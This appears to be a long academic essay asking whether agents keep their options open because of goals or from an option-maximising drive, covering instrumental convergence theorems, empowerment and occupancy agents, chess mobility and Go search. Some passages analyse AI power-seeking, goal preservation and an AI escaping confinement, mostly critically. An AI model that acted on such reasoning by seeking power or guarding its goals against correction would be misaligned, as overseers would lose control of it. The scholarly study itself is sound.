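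Gallow finds that agents with later choices are biased towards keeping them. In one case, an agent called Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are five prizes, the first has a 1/5 chance of being the best, so Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5. The same bias can lead Sia to take deadly risks. In another case, Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and if it survives it faces the same choice again. With at most ten rounds there are eleven plans, and only one of them stops immediately. If Sia is equally likely to choose each plan, it pulls the trigger at least once with probability 10/11.

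Another dispute concerns Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their goals. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep its present desires and later choose between two prizes, or change its desires in a way that guarantees it will choose the first. Keeping them again leaves two possible outcomes rather than one, so if Sia's desires are random and the outcomes' utilities are independent draws, it will prefer to keep them with probability 2/3. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They argue that abandoning a goal is not a failure to pursue a goal the agent still has. Gallow's calculation is compatible with this, since it applies only when an agent uses its present desires to decide whether to change them.

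Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the counting itself. If we replace room A with 97 rooms, in each of which the agent counts sheep slightly differently, the same reasoning favours the red door by 97 to 3. We could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep rooms alike, which restores the blue door's probability of 3/4. But then the answer depends on our judgement about which outcomes differ in ways that matter. Path counting had the same weakness when lines painted on a floor divided one option into ten.

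Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by rearranging their utilities. He values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would give him a robber's utilities, but it does not follow that he could easily have become a robber. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but add that doing so may be hard.

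An agent will also not necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the argument first needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. It considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither kind supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

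These criticisms weaken the theorems more as forecasts than as explanations. The count gives a reasonable default when we know nothing about an agent's goals, but we should use the goals themselves if we know them. Either way, the agent keeps its options open because of what it may do with them.

### No single measure of options

Tarsney identifies a limit that affects both explanations. Suppose an agent must choose between two machines, an eraser and a booster, either of which will send it to one of four rooms. The eraser lets the agent rule out one room, then picks among the other three with equal probability. The booster lets the agent raise the probability of one room to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

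| What the agent wants | Expected utility with the eraser | Expected utility with the booster |
|---|---|---|
| Any room except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one of the rooms | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should choose the eraser, and one that is hard to please should choose the booster. Neither machine gives more power for every kind of goal. Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict which of any two a random agent is more likely to choose. To predict that, we first need to know something about how the agent's goals arose.

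An agent that maximises its options would choose the eraser, which gives it 0.42 bits of empowerment against 0.21 for the other machine. That is a bad choice if the agent wants only one room. Empowerment needs no goal because it treats all outcomes alike, so it cannot distinguish avoiding the worst outcome from obtaining the best.

The difficulty disappears for an agent that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Every utility function ranks that ability at or near the top, ignoring what the agent must give up to acquire it. Tarsney expects the argument to be less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky. One agent can also have this kind of power without leaving others with less. For example, if each of several friends would accept any pizza topping another suggested, each has absolute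 power over the topping.

### The tunnel

The theorems start with agents that already have goals. In his TEDx talk, Wissner-Gross tried to explain where the goals come from. He suggested that agents pursue a goal when accepting fewer options now will give them more later. A traveller goes through a tunnel to reach many different places beyond it, and an investor ties up money to have more in the future. Wissner-Gross sees winning at chess the same way.

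The argument works mathematically if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose an agent in a valley has three possible moves per step. A tunnel would leave it only one move at each of the first two steps, but ten at every step after that. Over three steps, the valley offers 3³ = 27 paths and the tunnel 10. Over four steps, the valley offers 81 and the tunnel 100. An agent that prefers the option with more paths will therefore favour the tunnel once it looks at least four steps ahead. It will behave as if its goal were to get through the tunnel, although nobody gave it that goal.

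Counting the futures open to an agent yields an intermediate goal, which utility theory explains just as easily. This option-first account can explain why a player tries to win only if winning opens more futures than losing. A professional may gain prize money and invitations from a victory. Two friends playing a game on the last evening of a holiday gain nothing comparable, but they may still try hard to win. If a gambler offers one of them a large sum to lose, the option-first account predicts that the player will accept, while a player who wants to win may refuse. A defender can answer that refusing protects the player's reputation and so keeps other options open, but this requires a way to measure those options independently of the player's decision.

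### Which room to enter

The tunnel argument also gives no reason to prefer B, C or D. An agent that maximises path entropy takes the blue door because it leads to three futures. Once in the hall, the agent is indifferent between the rooms because each offers one future. A utility maximiser takes the blue door to reach a particular room and goes straight there.

The difference is hard to see from the choice of door. The table compares a utility maximiser whose goal we draw at random with two option maximisers. The occupancy agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, counting only the variety of its own actions, without discounting. The path-entropy agent always takes the door with more varied futures, then picks a room at random.

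| Agent | Takes the blue door if it can choose a room | Takes the blue door if a machine chooses the room | Enters the same room when we repeat the free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | 3/4 | 1/2 | Always |
| Occupancy agent | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Path-entropy agent | Always | Always | 1/3 |

A crowd of utility maximisers with random goals therefore chooses doors in the same proportions as a crowd of occupancy agents with no goals. We could tell the two kinds apart by watching each agent twice rather than once, because a utility maximiser with a stable goal returns to its favourite room, while an occupancy agent returns to the room it chose first only one time in four. If we moved the contents of the utility maximiser's favourite room to room A, it would switch to the red door.

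The two also differ if the agent can wait in the hall. With three steps left, the occupancy agent has ten paths, seven of which begin with waiting, so it waits with probability 7/10. A utility maximiser that already knows which room it wants gains nothing by waiting.

### Goals that end the agent's options

Looking far enough ahead can justify entering a tunnel, but not an act that leaves the agent with no future. Suppose a parent runs back into a burning house, expecting to save a child and die. Looking further ahead only increases the number of futures the parent gives up. A utility function can represent the choice by ranking the child's survival above the parent's own. The occupancy agent sometimes takes a fatal action by chance, as it did on the ledge, but no more often when its death would save someone.

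A defender of the option-first view could include the child's futures in the count. But someone then has to decide whose futures to include and how much weight to give each. A parent who would die for their own child but not for a stranger's weights the two children's futures differently, and that weighting is a preference.

Less drastic choices raise the same problem. Gallow mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so he could not follow the Sirens, and people who reasonably prefer a short menu because choosing from a long one takes effort. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible will not stop to gather resources. The goals-first account can explain why agents usually gather options and why they sometimes give them up. The option-first account needs a longer horizon or a wider count to explain the exceptions, and only the wider count could help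 in the burning house.

### Control before intelligence

Wissner-Gross claimed in an io9 interview that the drive to control the future comes before intelligence. He also described an early simulation in which an agent on a pogo stick pushed up and down in a particular pattern until it broke the simulation. He compared this to an AI trying to escape from confinement.

However, to keep its options open, an agent has to predict where its actions will lead. Wissner-Gross and Freer's method makes those predictions by calculating the possible paths from the laws of the simulated system, so it starts with much of the ability that the claim is meant to explain. Montezuma's Revenge also suggests the opposite order, because DQN could not pursue the options outside the first room until better exploration made them reachable. That example is limited because DQN was learning from a task reward.

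A weaker claim, that pressure to gain control leads agents to develop better predictions, is more plausible. Researchers could test it by starting with agents that have no model of their surroundings and rewarding them only for control. The claim would gain support if those agents learned to predict well and then handled unrelated tasks better than agents rewarded for an equally demanding task.

### Could selection have turned options into goals?

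The best reply for the option-first view is that animals may now want food, safety and company for their own sake because wanting them kept their ancestors' options open. A goal could then outlast its original purpose, just as people can still like sugar when it harms them. This would explain why someone tries to win a game with nothing at stake, and why pursuing a goal can occasionally lead to death.

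Wissner-Gross suggested to io9 that some environments change too fast for natural selection to keep up, which leaves a niche for organisms that can model their surroundings and adapt within a lifetime. That may explain why intelligence is useful, but it does not show that selection favoured goals according to the options they preserved.

Keeping options open and leaving descendants often go together, so the evidence would have to separate them. A test case would be an inherited preference that gives an animal more surviving offspring but a shorter and more restricted life. The preference should spread if selection favours descendants and become rarer if it favours the animal's own options. A defender of the view that options come first could count the descendants' options as well, but that total rises with the number of descendants, so the theory would need some other prediction to distinguish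 it from ordinary natural selection.

Researchers could run a version of this test in a simulation. They would give agents randomly varied reward functions and let them reproduce, with some rewards leading to long, flexible lives and others to many offspring. They would fix the measure of options and its time horizon before starting. The reply would gain support if that measure was better than the number of offspring at predicting which reward functions survived.

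Even if the options-first account succeeded, options would be deeper than goals only in the historical sense, and the goals would be no less real now. A parent in a burning house wants to save the child, whatever kept earlier generations alive. The account also would not explain a chess program that pursues wins because its designer assigned them a reward of +1.

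## What simulated agents that maximise options do

Simulations let researchers study how an agent behaves without a task reward, which they can't do with animals because an animal's wants can't be removed. Researchers have run such simulations with carts, discs, mice and a four-legged robot. Some of these agents find food, balance poles and escape from predators. Their behaviour depends heavily on what the programmers put into the simulated world in place of the reward.

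### The four demonstrations

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied their causal entropic force to four mechanical systems. One was the particle that it pushed to the middle of a box. Another was a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force pushed only the cart, but the cart swung the pole upright and kept it there, swaying slightly like a person standing still. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that an upright pole needs little energy to tip to any other angle. A whirling pole would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, so its possible movements would be less varied.

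The other two systems imitate tests from animal psychology. To test tool use, researchers see whether a chimpanzee or crow will use one object to reach another. The simulated version had a large disc, a loose small disc and a second small disc stuck inside a tube too narrow for the large one. The force acted on the large disc, which knocked the loose disc into the tube. The impact released the stuck disc, and the large disc then pushed it around.

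In the cooperation test, two animals must pull both ends of a string together to bring an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated this with two discs in separate compartments, each with a handle on one end of a string that ran round a bar carrying a third disc. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pulling together was much more effective than pulling alone, and the starting positions so that if the discs mistimed their pulls, one would lose its end of the string. The program applied a separate causal entropic force to each of these two discs. They lined up, pushed down on the handles together and brought the third disc into their compartments.

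Nobody told the program to raise the pole or free the stuck disc, but it had the exact laws of the simulated world, whereas a crow has to work out how the objects in front of it will behave. Freeing the disc also raised the path entropy directly, because the measure covers every part of the system and a free disc can follow more paths than a stuck one.

The interesting behaviour also required a strong enough force and a long enough horizon. For the cart and pole, the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity, about a second for a one-metre pole. With a horizon of a tenth of a second, almost none of the futures in the calculation would include a large swing.

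Wissner-Gross and Freer described the last two results as the first time a simple physical process had passed such animal tests. In the paper itself, they report no success rates and no comparison with agents that seek a reward. If Kappen is right that the exact force on the particle and the cart is zero, the movement must have come from the walls or from how the program estimated the force.

### The dispute over the demonstrations

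Wissner-Gross made larger claims in interviews. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he said the software, Entropica, "self-determines what its own objective is". This is only partly true, because nobody specified raising the pole as a goal, but the programmers chose path entropy as the quantity to maximise. The computer scientist Jeff Clune told Inside Science that he would like to better understand how the software achieved its results. He had some reservations, but thought they might come from differences in jargon between fields.

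The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were more critical in the New Yorker. According to Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, one of their objections was that the physics is made up, since real particles do not behave as if they look ahead. Ball replied that physicists often build intuition by exploring what would happen under a law that may not be real. Davis thought the disagreement partly reflected their disciplines, because a physicist may admire a single equation that produces roughly intelligent behaviour, whereas psychologists and AI researchers want explanatory or computational power and care little about simplicity.

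Ball at first objected to the criticism, but became more sympathetic to it after watching a promotional video for Entropica. According to the video, the software could reproduce complex human behaviours and earn money trading stocks without being instructed to. Ball asked whether it had made real money or only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation. He still considered the paper interesting exploratory physics, but thought the video's claims went far beyond the evidence.

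Readers also objected online that anyone can run a simulation, see where the discs end up, and then call one disc a hand, another a tool and the third a piece of food. This is a little unfair to Wissner-Gross and Freer, who modelled their puzzles on existing animal tests and so had the roles in mind from the start. But the labels don't affect the calculation. If the stuck disc represented a wasps' nest, the large disc would still knock it loose, whereas a crow would probably leave it alone.

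### Occupancy agents and their reward-seeking rivals

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran more informative experiments because they compared each occupancy agent with a reward-seeking agent in the same world. One world was a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. An agent could stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out died. In the main experiment, an agent could store 100 units and gained 10 from each visit to food.

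The rival agent received a reward for food. A pure reward maximiser can settle into a fixed routine, so Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the rival take a random action on some steps. They adjusted how often it did so until both agents lived equally long on average. Without this adjustment, one agent might have covered more ground simply by living longer.

In runs of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent visited all four rooms, while the rival agent spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved entirely at random starved before it had explored much of the grid. The occupancy agent wandered when it had plenty of energy, but headed for food with almost no variation when it had little.

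In the other worlds, the rival received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive:

| World | Occupancy agent | Rival rewarded for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, cat and one food source | Circled an obstacle about equally often in each direction | Made up to 90% of its circuits clockwise |
| Cart and pole | Swung the pole through a wide range of angles | Kept the pole nearly upright |
| Four-legged robot | Made long excursions at many speeds | Stayed closer to its starting point, often without moving along |

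The mouse was the agent, and the cat was a simple program that tended to move towards it. The mouse had a home that the cat could not enter. The mouse often approached the cat and then ran round the obstacle with the cat behind it, which left the food unguarded. It kept away from the cat when its energy was high, but risked being caught to reach the food when it was close to starving.

The robot learned by trial and error to stay on its feet, walk, spin and sometimes jump. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then added a food source and an energy store. A robot that started far from the food went straight to it, then wandered away after its first meal.

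These comparisons show that the occupancy agent varies its behaviour at suitable times, but its rival was weak. The rival was just as likely to take a random step when nearly starving as when full, so it could not safely travel far from food. A better rival would seek food and vary its actions mainly when it was safe. An agent trained by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a reward for food might do this. The occupancy agent's greater variability is also unsurprising, because it was built to maximise variety.

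### Energy, death and the reward for survival

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that goal-directed behaviour does not require a reward. Their agents approached food and fled from the cat although no designer had set eating or escaping as a goal. Kiefer suggests that the agents behave this way because they take the longer term into account, which keeps them from simply choosing the most unpredictable action at each step.

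Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also say that internal energy and ending states are critical to the interesting behaviour. A short calculation shows how much these contribute. The cart always has five available actions until the run ends. The entropy of its choice is

H = ln 5 − divergence from an even choice

so maximising H is the same as receiving ln 5 = 1.61 for every step alive and paying a cost for departing from random behaviour. An agent that chooses evenly among all five actions pays nothing and keeps the full 1.61. One that chooses evenly between two of them pays 0.92 and keeps 0.69. One that has only a single safe action, and always takes it, pays 1.61 and keeps nothing for that step.

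The rival agent received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed alive. Changing this to 1.61 would not change its behaviour, because the change would multiply all its totals by the same number. Both agents in the cart-and-pole experiment therefore had an incentive to survive, and the occupancy agent was also penalised for being predictable. The experiment compared two ways of surviving rather than an agent with a reward and one without. The same calculation applies in the open parts of the grid, where the occupancy agent has nine actions. Near a wall it has fewer, so its reward for being alive is smaller there.

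The conclusion still holds in a narrower sense, because a designer need not reward eating to get an agent that looks for food. But an agent rewarded only for survival also looks for food, because it needs food to survive, and utility theory would give the same explanation. We therefore cannot tell from food-seeking alone whether options or goals come first. The agents differ more once they are safe, when the occupancy agent wanders and the survival agent has no reason to.

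A simulation can show that a rule can produce a behaviour, but not that an animal follows that rule. A well-fed mouse might wander because it values variety, because exploration helped its ancestors find food, or because its nervous system is noisy. All three would produce similar movement on a grid. The simulation becomes useful evidence about mice if it predicts something more specific that researchers then measure, such as how much their movements should vary at each level of hunger.

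### Balancing with empowerment

Researchers have tested empowerment mostly on poles and pendulums. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), an agent learned to swing up a pendulum reliably without knowing its physics in advance. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) describes controllers that used empowerment to balance a single pole, a double pole, and a pole on a cart. The controllers had limited power, because an agent with unlimited force could push the system into any state without skilful control.

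*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) directly compares empowerment with task rewards. An agent trained only on empowerment learned to swing up the pole on a cart, and ended up performing about as well as agents trained on two rewards designed for the task. In a related pendulum experiment, the agent took about 10 rounds of training to learn which positions gave it the most influence, and the next 40 to learn how to reach them.

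Empowerment favours the upright position because small pushes there have large effects. In the earlier example, a ball's distance from a hilltop doubles at each step, while its distance from the bottom of a valley halves. Suppose an agent can push the ball by any amount between −1 and 1 after each doubling or halving. Starting at the hilltop, the agent can put the ball anywhere between −3 and 3 after two steps. Starting at the bottom of the valley, the range is only −1.5 to 1.5. If a sensor measures the ball's position with the same small error in both places, the hilltop provides one more bit of empowerment. Gravity amplifies pushes on an upright pole in the same way.

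These tasks suit empowerment because the position the designers want happens to give the agent the most control. A crane operator usually wants the load to hang still, but an agent that maximised empowerment might try to swing it overhead. Engineers also already know how to balance a pole. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a general measure of control can replace a hand-written reward for some tasks than that it can for most.

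Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested empowerment agents in their own simulations. On the grid, an agent that looked five steps ahead moved back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach many squares, and the food. On the cart, an agent that looked three steps ahead kept the pole close to upright. Both behaved much more predictably than the occupancy agents.

### Searching for uncertain food

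In those grid experiments, the agents knew where to find food and could count on it. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made food uncertain in a 2026 experiment. They placed two food sources in opposite corners of a 5 × 5 grid. In one version, a full source has an 80% chance of staying full at each step, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. An agent can store 30 units of energy, and a meal provides up to 15.

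The occupancy agent regularly travelled between the two food sources. It varied its choices when it had more than about 15 units of energy, and focused much more on reaching food when it had less. The active inference agent tended to settle near one source, which kept it fed and let it check whether food was available.

A setting, d, controlled how consistently the active inference agent took the action with the best score, and therefore how closely it kept to one source. As Mylonas and Moreno-Bote raised d from 0.5 to 10, the agent lived longer, but the entropy of its positions fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats. That is like going from an even spread over 15 of the 25 squares to an even spread over two.

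At d = 0.8, the two kinds of agent had similar lifespans and similarly varied choices, but the occupancy agent travelled between the sources 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for the active inference agent. An agent can therefore choose actions at random without exploring, because it can make many varied moves around one spot.

This comparison is fairer than the one with the four rooms, because Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried a range of settings for the active inference agent. That agent's choices became less varied as its energy fell, just like the occupancy agent's. Finding the same pattern in hungry animals would therefore not be evidence for the occupancy principle in particular.

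The empowerment agent also stayed near one source, largely because of its five-step horizon. The opposite corner is eight steps away, so the agent could not include a meal there in its calculation. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote did not test a ten-step horizon because it would have required far more computation than for the other two agents.

### Groups that keep their futures open

Options might also explain why animals stay together. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Richard Mann and Roman Garnett imagine eight agents choosing between a door that leads to four possible futures and a door that leads to one, without knowing which is which. Mann and Garnett calculate how the group would divide in each of the two possible cases if every future were equally likely, and average the results. The probability that all eight choose the same door is 17%, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a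 coin.

Mann and Garnett then replace the four futures and the one with a branching tree of unknown size behind each door. If no branch ever ends, this leads to a simple rule for an agent that sees what others have done. If A agents have gone through one door and B through the other, the next agent takes the first door with probability

(A + 1) / (A + B + 2)

After three agents have gone through the left door and one through the right, the next goes left with probability 4/6. If a door may lead to no futures, the agents have a stronger tendency to stay together.

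This tendency could protect a group. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of noticing a danger behind one of two doors, and otherwise has no reason to prefer either door. A lone agent would avoid the danger 55% of the time. If one agent's discovery turned the whole group away, a group of eight would avoid it 78% of the time. Mann and Garnett's model comes close to this result when many futures are likely to end early.

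The argument has a gap, however, because in each possible world the agents in the calculation go towards the better door with probability 4/5, which they could do only if they knew which door was better. If they do not know, eight separate coin tosses give the group an average path entropy of 16 bits, while Mann and Garnett's more cohesive distribution gives only 14.7. Following the others does not give an uninformed agent more futures when the others are equally uninformed. The result is a better description of an observer's uncertainty about the group than of a choice that would keep the agents' options open. Mann and Garnett suppose that animals have evolved social rules that tend to maximise entropy, not that they calculate it.

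In *Intrinsically Motivated Collective Motion* (2019), Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner simulated agents that each saw the others as an image on a simple retina and moved to keep as many different future views as possible within reach. The agents stayed together, moved in the same direction and rarely collided, although the program contained no rule for any of these. Charlesworth and Turner also trained a neural network on the simulated movements, and it learned a shortcut that imitated the search through possible futures. An animal might therefore behave this way without doing the full search. But models with built-in rules for staying close and lining up also produce flocks, so the agents' resemblance to a flock does not show which rule birds follow.

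### Noise and missed information

An agent that values unpredictable outcomes may spend its time watching noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. The weight β on unpredictable outcomes was zero in most of their experiments. When they raised it, the agent spent more time in the noisy room. The attraction was weaker when the agent looked further ahead, because without control of its movements it could not count on reaching food.

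A similar pattern appeared on the cart's track when pushes failed at random on the right-hand half. With β = 0, the agent avoided that half more as failures became more common. With β = 1, it preferred that half, most strongly at an intermediate failure rate. For some settings, this preference considerably shortened its life. The four-legged robot also preferred noisy ground when β was high, but tended to avoid it when the noise was strong enough to make the robot fall.

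In another experiment, a preference for unpredictability is presented as a basic form of altruism. An agent shares a grid with a pet that moves at random, and can use a lever to open or close a fence that confines the pet. With β = 0, the agent leaves the fence open about half the time. With β = 1, it leaves the fence open almost all the time, even though this means giving up some use of the lever. The pet's position is part of the agent's state, so freeing the pet makes that state harder to predict. The agent would do the same for a ball that rolled at random, and would have no reason to free a pet that always walked the same route. "Altruism" is therefore a label much like "tool" and "food" in the 2013 demonstrations.

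Agents can also prefer noise to information. Viteri and colleagues proved in 2026 that this happens under several kinds of intrinsic reward, even if the agent finds the best possible policy. In one example, an agent maximises how evenly it spreads its time over three states. It could learn an unknown fact about its world, but under every best policy it goes to an uninformative random state and stays there. In the machine with an alarm and a display, an agent rewarded for surprising observations leaves the display on and never inspects the alarm. It already knows the rule behind the display's random output, so it learns nothing from the surprises.

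An agent rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about the world does inspect the alarm, provided later rewards count for less than earlier ones. But even a reward for changing one's beliefs can favour the wrong choice. Suppose an agent can learn the results of four coin tosses all at once, or only three of them, one at a time. One reward that Viteri and colleagues studied adds up how much the agent changes its probability for each of the 16 possible sets of results. Learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three in sequence earns 1 per toss, or 3 in total, so the agent chooses the option that gives it less information.

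## Chess and Go as test cases

The rules of a board game define the legal moves separately from the winning conditions, so we can count a player's options without knowing the goal. This was harder to do with simulated discs and carts. Wissner-Gross cites both chess and Go as support for his view, and told io9 that good players "try to preserve as much freedom of action as possible". A psychiatrist had already tested a similar idea in chess in 1950.

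### Mobility in master games

An early paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon on programming a computer to play chess listed fifteen features of a position for the machine to evaluate. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater (1950) thought three might be enough: the pieces each side has left, the arrangement of the pawns, and mobility, the number of legal moves a player has. He examined mobility in master games from seven tournaments and matches.

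In 78 games that ended in a win by the 40th move, both players' mobility rose as they brought out their pieces and fell as they exchanged them. The winners had more legal moves on average, and their lead grew as the games went on.

Slater then took 380 games that had reached the 20th move without either player winning material, and compared mobility at that point with the final result. The points lay close to a straight line:

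f = 0.086 + 1.658M

Here f is White's wins minus Black's wins, divided by the number of games, and M is White's lead in mobility. Slater prints M as a simple difference but says that it runs from −1 to +1, so he probably divided the difference by the two players' total. If so, 40 legal moves for White against 32 for Black give M = 0.11 and f = 0.27, which means White wins 27 more games than Black in every hundred. An extra pawn for White at the 20th move was also worth 0.27. With equal mobility f is 0.086, which presumably reflects the advantage of moving first.

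Slater measured how well mobility predicts single games with an error score, which was 89 points per hundred for random guesses. This fits the average distance between guess and result if a White win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a Black win as −1. If the three results are equally common, a random guess is off by one 4/9 of the time and by two 2/9 of the time, which averages 0.89. The score can't be the share of wrong guesses, because a random guess would then be wrong only 67% of the time.

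Ranking the games by mobility cut the score to 63, and adding material cut it to 55. Slater called this efficiency "rather low". If the score measures average distance, forecasting a draw every time would score 67, so mobility alone was only slightly better than that. But no forecast from the 20th move could be perfect, because players later make mistakes that give up winning positions. Slater estimated from the world champion Alexander Alekhine's notes on his tournament games that such mistakes alone produce an error of about 40.

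Slater concluded that a computer might play tolerable chess if, apart from immediate tactics, it maximised the difference between its own mobility and its opponent's. He speculated that the same would hold for many other games, "from draughts to war".

### Shirts and promotions

MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing were less convinced in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful sign of who stood better in normal play, but said it did not follow that a player should try to maximise it. He compared this to studying the laundry of men in various positions and concluding that the way to get ahead in life is to send a large number of shirts to the wash each week.

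A common opening illustrates Turing's worry. Suppose each player has moved the king's pawn two squares. If White brings the queen out to the edge of the board, White has 39 possible next moves, ignoring Black's reply. The usual move, bringing out the king's knight, leaves only 27. A player who maximised mobility one move ahead would therefore choose the queen move, which chess teachers warn beginners against because Black can develop pieces while chasing the queen.

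Turing's target was mobility at the next move or two, since he thought it impossible to foresee mobility many moves ahead. Slater had proposed maximising it over a series of moves, and Wissner-Gross and Freer's method also looks ahead to a fixed horizon. Looking further ahead could reveal the trouble with the queen, so the laundry argument is weaker against these two approaches than against a player who looks only one move ahead.

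The statistician I. J. Good thought mobility might be enough to judge a quiet position, but not one in which a player can force the opponent's replies with checks and captures. In his view, a machine would need to work through those forcing moves first and apply mobility only to the positions where they ended. Slater agreed. F. L. Stumpers added that masters of the 1920s had moved away from mobility. In Alekhine's Defence, for example, Black moves a knight around the board without gaining any mobility.

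Slater replied that Turing's analogy treats mobility as a result of strategic advantage, whereas a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of advantage. That order fits Slater's view but doesn't prove it. A stronger player may gain mobility early through good moves that would have won anyway, just as a man who expects a promotion may start sending more shirts to the laundry before it comes through.

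Dap Hartmann later analysed 60,177 positions from grandmaster games. He noted that researchers count mobility in several ways, such as legal moves or squares attacked, and that these counts are highly correlated. Levene and Fenner report in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* that he found a strong correlation between a player's choices per move and the proportion of games won. They point out that he and his predecessors summarised individual moves and did not directly test whether players win by keeping mobility high for several moves in a row. Analysing more games could not settle whether pursuing mobility wins games, because that requires an experiment in which a player is made to pursue it.

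### Programs that play for mobility

Turing had recommended this kind of experiment, with a person following written rules if no computer was available. Tom Murphy VII carried one out in "Elo World", a paper in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019* (2019). SIGBOVIK is a joke conference, but Murphy did run the tournament, in which dozens of programs played one another hundreds of times. Many followed a single simple rule, such as crowding round the enemy king. One always chose the move that left its opponent the fewest legal moves, and broke ties at random.

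| Player | Rating on the tournament's own scale |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, a strong chess program, given about a second per move | 2644 |
| Chessmaster, a 1989 console game, at its easiest level | 776 |
| Stockfish with seven moves in eight replaced by random ones | 601 |
| Leaves the opponent the fewest moves | 597 |
| Random legal moves | 439 |
| Uses Stockfish to find the move that helps its opponent most | 189 |

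The mobility rule did better than every other simple rule in the tournament. Its rating implies that it would score about 71% against random play, counting a draw as half a win. Pursuing mobility therefore helps a player, contrary to the strictest reading of the laundry argument, but it helps little on its own. The program looked only one move ahead, ignored its own mobility, and could not tell checkmate from stalemate, a draw in which the opponent also has no legal move. Slater's proposal, with tactics and both players' mobility included, would be a stronger test.

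Slater's proposal also differs from Wissner-Gross and Freer's. Causal path entropy covers the whole system, so in chess it would rate a position higher for giving the opponent more possible moves. Slater subtracted those moves, and Murphy's program tried to eliminate them.

A program can also favour mobility without being designed to. Beal and Smith (1994) had a chess program look several moves ahead and score the positions it reached with random numbers. With a one-move search, this method plays at random, but the program's play improved rapidly as it searched deeper.

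Levene and Fenner explain this by the way such a program searches, which assumes that the program will choose the highest score available on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the lowest. Suppose one move leaves the opponent a single reply and another leaves three, and every resulting position gets a random score between 0 and 1. The first move is worth 1/2 on average and the second 1/4, the average of the lowest of three scores. The second move comes out worse three times in four. On the program's own turns, by contrast, having three choices is better than having one, as in the two-door example.

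The random scores act as a randomly drawn goal, and the program favours mobility because it will later pick whichever option suits that goal. This is an instance of the goals-first explanation. Favouring mobility does not guarantee good chess, but Levene and Fenner prove that deeper search helps under certain conditions, chiefly that good moves leave the player with sufficiently more choices later, and the opponent with sufficiently fewer, than bad moves do. They consider this condition reasonable for chess and for Othello, where restricting the opponent is a well-known mid-game strategy.

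### What a Go program counts

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround more territory than their opponent and capturing any groups of enemy stones they completely surround. Wissner-Gross and Freer open their paper by noting that programs had begun to beat people at Go "by maximizing accessible future game states". Ball (2013) similarly described the idea as seeking the greatest number of options at all points in the future.

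Taken literally, this would be a poor way to play. Wherever Black puts the first stone, White has 360 empty points to choose from. Captures and a few forbidden moves create differences later, but Levene and Fenner give Go as a game in which positions the same number of turns ahead have roughly the same number of possible moves. Like the walker in the ring of cells, a player who counted moves would have little reason to prefer one point to another.

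In support of their statement, Wissner-Gross and Freer cite Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, which describes Monte Carlo tree search. Earlier programs had struggled because nobody could write a good formula for judging a Go position. The new method judges a position by playing many quick games from it. Each simulated game has four stages:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that have scored best so far, until it reaches the edge of the tree of positions it has stored.
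2. It finishes the game with fast, partly random moves for both players.
3. It records the result for every stored position that the game passed through.
4. It adds one new position to the tree.

The value of a move is W/N, where N is the number of simulated games that began with it and W is the total reward from those games. The reward comes only at the end of each game. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, W/N is the proportion of those games won.

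Wissner-Gross described this more accurately in the io9 interview, where he said that the best move "preserves the greatest fraction of possible wins". The paper and the interview treat the two descriptions as if they supported the same theory, but they can recommend different moves. Suppose a player has three moves, and that all the continuations after each one are equally likely:

| Move | Possible continuations | Continuations won | Proportion won |
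|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| B | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| C | 10 | 9 | 90% |

A player who maximised accessible future states would choose A, while one who maximised winning futures would choose B. A program that compares W/N, the fraction of futures that are wins, would choose C, which has the fewest futures.

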